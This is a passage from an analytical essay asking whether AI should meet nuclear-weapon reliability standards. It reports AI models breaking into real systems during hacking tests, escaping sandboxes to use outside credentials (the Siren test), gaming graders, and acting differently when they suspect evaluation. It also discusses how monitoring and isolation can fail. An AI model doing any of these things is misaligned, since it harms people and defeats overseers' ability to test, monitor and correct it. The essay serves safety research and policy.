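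Pope also thinks no one should demand perfect resistance to attack. Extreme pain or hunger could make any person act badly, yet most people are decent and try to avoid such situations. Similarly, an AI that dislikes being jailbroken could help to protect itself. Pope accepts that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but says this possibility does not mean that developers face an adversary in training now. Pope argues that developers should aim never to create a hostile AI, rather than try to build defences that could withstand any hostile AI.

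Even on these assumptions, developers have reason to plan for an opponent. If 1% of models turn out badly, and developers train 100 of them, the chance that at least one is bad is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

if the failures are independent. Pope put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5%, which is low by the standards of the debate but 50,000 times one in a million. And safeguards against a hostile model matter only when training has failed, so designers should judge them by how well they would work against one, however rare hostile models are.

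Training can also find flaws without any intelligence looking for them, with much the same effect as a planned attack. Much of training now works by trial and error, with rewards for answers that pass a test. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more capable systems are better at gaming these rewards. Suppose an automatic grader wrongly passes one bad answer in 100,000. If a model produces ten million bad answers during training, the grader will reward about 100 of them, and the model will learn to produce more like them.

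What a model learns this way need not amount to a plan against its developer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames the year's incidents on poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

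These findings suggest recklessness more than disloyalty. But the two-person rule for nuclear weapons guards against careless people as well as traitors, and AI developers have just as much reason to plan for both.

### Whether anyone would notice

Developers rely on tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and both are becoming less reliable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, which makes it more important to see what the agents are doing. The underlying study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

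One problem is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. In a pre-release AISI trial, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology reports about 29% for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, but that figure comes from Anthropic's own tests, so the two are not directly comparable.

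If a model behaved well only when it suspected a test, most of the evidence from testing would be worthless. Suppose researchers run 1,000 trials and see no bad behaviour. By the 3/*n* rule, they can normally say with 95% confidence that the rate of bad behaviour is below 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of the trials, only 40 trials show how it acts when unsuspecting, and the upper limit on its rate of bad behaviour in that condition is 3/40, or 7.5%.

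That is the pessimistic reading. A model may consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, and even a model that believes it is being tested may not act differently. If a model were as suspicious in deployment as in testing, its good behaviour in tests would carry over. Suspicion can also make behaviour worse, as when Mythos 5 concluded that real people were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests it thinks the situation is not real.

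Researchers can partly measure the effect by reading a model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how Anthropic uses tools that do this to judge whether a model's suspicion that it was being tested influenced a specific choice. Such suspicion influenced a choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticizes Anthropic for not reporting whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how far to discount the good results.

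Failures can also go unnoticed after they happen. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a fourth incident, from January, which became known only in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts, which flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude and found no other incident as serious.

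AI developers have an advantage here over the US Navy. John Walker's copying left no trace that an inspector could find, but an AI agent's actions usually leave a record that people can search months later. The record helps only if the damage can still be reversed by then and the search, which itself relies on AI, correctly identifies the actions that caused it.

### Specification and understanding

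From 2015 to 2021 Byrnes worked as a physicist at an engineering firm, where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles launched from submarines. Byrnes was not an expert in that work but saw how they did it:

- They knew exactly what the device should do in every situation that mattered, and which temperatures, vibrations and attacks it would have to withstand.
- They understood it well enough to predict its overall performance from the tolerances and failure rates of its parts.
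- They compared those predictions with simulations and physical tests. The tests produced detailed measurements instead of a simple pass or fail, so a mismatch could reveal something nobody had thought of.
- They checked every step of assembly, ran realistic full-scale trials where they could, and investigated faults and near misses.

The method suits a sensor, whose specification might require a measurement every few milliseconds with noise below a set limit. Byrnes contrasts this with an AI that founds and runs a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have written a specification for Amazon's cloud-computing business, because Bezos and his employees had not yet invented it. Such an AI would be valuable because it would do things that nobody could have specified in advance.

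Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued for the opposite approach, calling it a serious mistake to reject the safety practices of other fields. Achiam imagined hundreds of pages setting out the right behaviour and acceptable errors for each use of AI. A commenter on Byrnes's essay notes that companies already write long specifications for their chatbots, covering topics such as medical advice and requests for weapons. Another commenter thinks this works fairly well for current models.

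Byrnes doubts that longer documents will help with more capable AI. An AI that follows only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes however long the list is, while one that follows the spirit would need only a single line telling it not to do bad things. Nobody yet knows how to build an AI that reliably follows the spirit.

Good results in familiar conditions are also weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. Byrnes gives the example of a car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track and then fails in cold rain. More laps on the track would not reveal the problem, but an engineer who understood how tyres grip a road could predict it.

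Byrnes still wants the strict method for AI because no other approach has given engineers a real chance of making something work the first time in a very new situation. The specification would probably describe an AI's motives instead of its actions. Byrnes admits not knowing how to write such a specification or test a system against it.

Warheads suggest a partial solution, since their safety specification lists only what must not happen. Engineers can forbid a nuclear detonation without describing every possible crash. A commenter on Byrnes's essay similarly recommends specifying the unwanted outcomes and the conditions that make them possible, a method associated with Leveson. But lawyers disagree about what breaks the law, while instruments can detect a nuclear detonation, so this approach should work best for harms that engineers can define physically, such as data leaving a building,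 and worst for harms like fraud or manipulation.

Developers also lack the understanding that let Sandia predict which part of a burning weapon would fail first. They can read some of a model's internal states but cannot use its weights to calculate how it will act in a new situation.

A safe state is easier to find, because a model cannot act when its chips have no power, and cutting the power requires no theory of intelligence. But a warhead's weak link melts on its own, while a person has to decide to switch off an AI and may not know there is a reason to. If the model has already copied itself elsewhere or released something harmful, switching it off comes too late. As more businesses and hospitals come to depend on AI, switching it off will also do harm, as switching off a power grid does.

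### Why 3.1% cannot be compared with one in a million

Developers publish failure rates for some behaviours. Anthropic tested how models act in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

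The figures appear to come from a test called Siren, which O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) describe in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. Siren gives a model a routine task and puts something useful for it just outside a faulty sandbox. Recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but misuse what they find much less often than earlier models did. Simple measures, such as telling the model the sandbox's rules, can make reaching outside up to 25 times rarer.

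The 3.1% rate is 31,000 times Walske's accident limit for a warhead, but the two numbers measure different things. Walske's limit applies to a nuclear detonation, while using a forbidden file is closer to the failure of one safety mechanism in the Goldsboro bomb, which still did not explode.

Both numbers are conditional, since a warhead's limit assumes a credible accident and Siren assumes a faulty sandbox and a temptation. To estimate the risk of disaster in real work, one would also need to know how often those conditions arise and how often misuse leads to disaster:

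P(disaster per task) = P(faulty sandbox and temptation) × P(misuse, given these) × P(disaster, given misuse)

Suppose one task in 1,000 involves a faulty sandbox and a temptation, and one misuse in a million leads to disaster. The chance per task is then

0.001 × 0.031 × 0.000001 = 3.1 × 10⁻¹¹

At a billion tasks a day, a disaster would happen about once a month. If only one misuse in a billion led to disaster, a disaster would happen about every 88 years. Nobody has measured the fraction of misuses that lead to disaster, and trials cannot safely measure it.

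The results are more useful for comparing models. The rate fell by a factor of more than 12 between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, a large improvement if the models took the scenarios equally seriously, which they may not have. Mythos 5.2 says it suspects a test more often than other recent Claude models do, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the rerun hacking test because of improved training or because they recognised it as a test.

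Anthropic states its overall conclusions in words. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown. If they do, it thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If "very unlikely" means 2%, and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the remaining risk could be as high as

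0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008

or 0.8%. Other readers would choose other numbers, but nobody could reasonably stretch these words to one in a million.

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" (Anthropic's *System Card*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), tentatively agrees that the risk is still low, but says that such ratings rest on "vibes". Anthropic collects a great deal of data and then makes a judgement, which Mowshowitz thinks is usually good. That is about as much as is expected of experts in ordinary security, but less than Walske's limit required.

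### Pace, users and authority

Nobody can derive an AI's reliability from its design, and the long record that aviation relies on is harder to build for frontier models. Aircraft makers introduce changes over decades, while Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 within weeks. Anthropic's risk report still relies partly on past experience, citing earlier models as evidence that new ones are unlikely to have severe hidden faults. This evidence is weakest after a large change, when developers most need it, and the report lists among its limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

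More than a billion people use AI, and companies vet very few of them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model that the company offers in two versions. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The application requirement resembles the vetting of nuclear crews and should reduce deliberate misuse, but it does much less about the model's own conduct. The July incident, for example, happened at a government laboratory, whose staff were about as trustworthy as users can be.

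AI also lacks a single authority that both pays for it and can refuse it. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be safely released, because the models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

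The sources are anonymous, and the article does not say what share of the staff agrees with them. In response, OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. These are real restraints, but each company decides whether to refuse its own models, would lose money by refusing one, and has no power to refuse a rival's.

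Competition also makes high reliability harder to achieve. A commenter on Byrnes's essay who has worked on large commercial computer systems says that beyond about 99.9% reliability, each further improvement is far more expensive than the last and requires giving up far more features and speed in making changes. Byrnes thinks existing AI companies lack the ability and the culture for this kind of engineering, and generally don't want to do it.

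### Refusing to deploy

If a strict guarantee is justified but unattainable, the obvious conclusion is that nobody should deploy the system. Under Walske's limit, ignorance about a new weapon counted against it. By the same rule, the lack of a specification or a theory for AI is a reason to refuse deployment rather than lower the standard.

The possible losses are also very unequal. Suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year, while extinction would kill eight billion people. A year's delay would then save more lives than it costs if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than

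1 million ÷ 8 billion = 1 in 8,000

Pope's 5% is 400 times as large, so someone who shares that fairly optimistic estimate should favour a year's delay if it would remove even one four-hundredth of the risk.

But the delay may not reduce the risk. Researchers would have to use the time well, and rivals would have to wait too. If one careful company stopped alone, the danger might stay the same or grow, which is why Anthropic gave up its earlier promise to pause.

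Merely withholding a model from release may also achieve little. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and the incidents of 2026 support this, since they happened during tests rather than customer use. A strict version of the argument would have to cover training and internal use. Few companies would impose that on themselves, so a government, or several acting together, would need the power to stop all of them. Even the Pentagon, which had such power over its own arsenal, was slow to use it on older warheads.

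### Strict guarantees for the parts around the AI

Another response is to demand strict guarantees only where engineers can provide them, as they can for locks and ciphers. For AI, these parts include verified kernels, one-way links, power switches and limits on outgoing data. AISI concluded from its own incident that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

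The other incidents strengthen this argument. In the four that Anthropic found, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected by mistake. At AISI, staff had turned the connection on. Test machines with no physical connection to the internet would have prevented all five incidents, whatever the models tried to do. Inspectors can also check a machine's physical connections much more easily than a model's motives.

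Better isolation for dangerous tests therefore seems worth investing in now. Isolation helps less once an AI is deployed, because customers pay for what a model does in the world. An AI that runs a company has to send messages, sign contracts and pay people, any of which could do harm. No filter can use a short list of rules to separate good business decisions from bad ones.

Some of the danger would also bypass the guaranteed part, as spies bypassed the ciphers. If the overall risk is 1% and a perfect barrier blocks 90% of it, the remaining risk is 0.1%. To reduce the risk to one in a million, the barrier would have to block 99.99% of it. A sealed test laboratory might come close to that, as long as no one inside acts on the model's output, but a general assistant with access to email, money and a billion people would not.

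### Ordinary standards

Supporters of ordinary standards can point out that known AI failures have so far been recoverable, and that finding and fixing them seems to work. Misuse in the sandbox test fell from 39% to 3.1% within months. Insisting on a guarantee that nobody can give might lead companies to write impressive safety documents instead of finding faults. If Pope is right that training is not a contest, a method that works 99% of the time is real progress, because no attacker will exploit the remaining 1%.

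Withholding AI also has dangers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, has used successive Claude models to look for security flaws. A Mozilla engineer quoted by Pogorelec says each round has left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Without the models, some of the bugs already found would still be there for criminals and foreign intelligence services to exploit.

These arguments are strong for present models, but companies now do less than even ordinary cost-benefit standards would require if everyone's losses were counted. A 0.1% chance of a $100 trillion loss is an expected loss of $100 billion. A company worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than its own value, so its own expected loss from the same risk is only $1 billion. A regulator that counted everyone's losses would therefore require far more protection than the company would choose.

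Fixing failures also depends on noticing them, which AISI says is becoming harder, and on being able to reverse them. Ordinary standards are no longer enough once a model can do irreversible harm. Developers would have to recognise that point before reaching it, using tests that models can increasingly detect. They would also have to decide in advance which test results should make them stop. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the company's next threshold for biological danger, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have crossed it.
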